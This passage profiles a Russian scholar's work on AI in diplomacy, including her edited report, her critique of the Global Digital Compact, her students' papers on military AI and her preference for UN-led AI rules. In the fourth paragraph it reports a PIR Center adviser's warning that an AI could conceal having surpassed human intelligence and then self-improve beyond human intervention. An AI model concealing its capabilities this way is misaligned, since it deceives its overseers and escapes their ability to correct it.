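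Her largest contribution is as editor of *Digital Technology and Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Diplomacy*, a report on AI as a tool for diplomats. She wrote the introduction, the conclusion and one section, and shares credit for another section with Anna Sytnik of St. Petersburg State University. The report's author list gives the posts she held from about 2021. Her earlier cyberdiplomacy article described a previous stage of this work, in which foreign ministries used big data to study public opinion, select audiences and trace hostile sources of information.

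Zinovieva's clearest views on AI policy appear in the commentary on the Global Digital Compact. The danger she links most directly to AI is disinformation. She also mentions the energy and water that data centers use and the damage from mining materials for AI chips. She warns about dependence on Western companies for technology in general, without singling out foreign AI models. She welcomes what she calls a recommendation for mandatory labeling of AI-generated content, but the compact only calls on companies to develop labels and similar measures.

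Zinovieva's students have written about military AI. She was listed as supervisor of Danil Kocherinsky's paper on the problems of using AI for military purposes, presented at Moscow State University's Lomonosov conference in 2025. She also supervised Daniil Dresvyanin's *From Big Data to Big Power* (2025), which argues that AI is undermining strategic stability and calls for new international agreements. The arguments in both papers are the students' own. Shitkov alone wrote a 2025 article on AI and big data in international relations.

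Her commentaries and the cyberdiplomacy article don't discuss loss of control over AI, the risk of human extinction, or alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). Her constructivist view of technology may help explain this, since it leaves little room for a system that no state controls. Others in Moscow do discuss loss of control. Yulia Tseshkovskaya, a member of the advisory board of the PIR Center, a Russian security think tank, warned at a seminar the center held with MGIMO that an AI could hide the fact that it had surpassed human intelligence. In the speech, quoted in PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025), she added that it might then improve itself too quickly for people to intervene.

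Zinovieva wants the UN to write the rules for AI. She and Bai listed the AI recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, among Western alternatives to UN cooperation. The contrast is less sharp than she suggests, because in 2019 the G20, which includes Russia and China, endorsed principles drawn from those recommendations. Although she criticized the compact, she supported its plans for an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. A month later the Trump administration said it rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI, so the forum she prefers lacks the support of the United States, whose companies build the most capable models.
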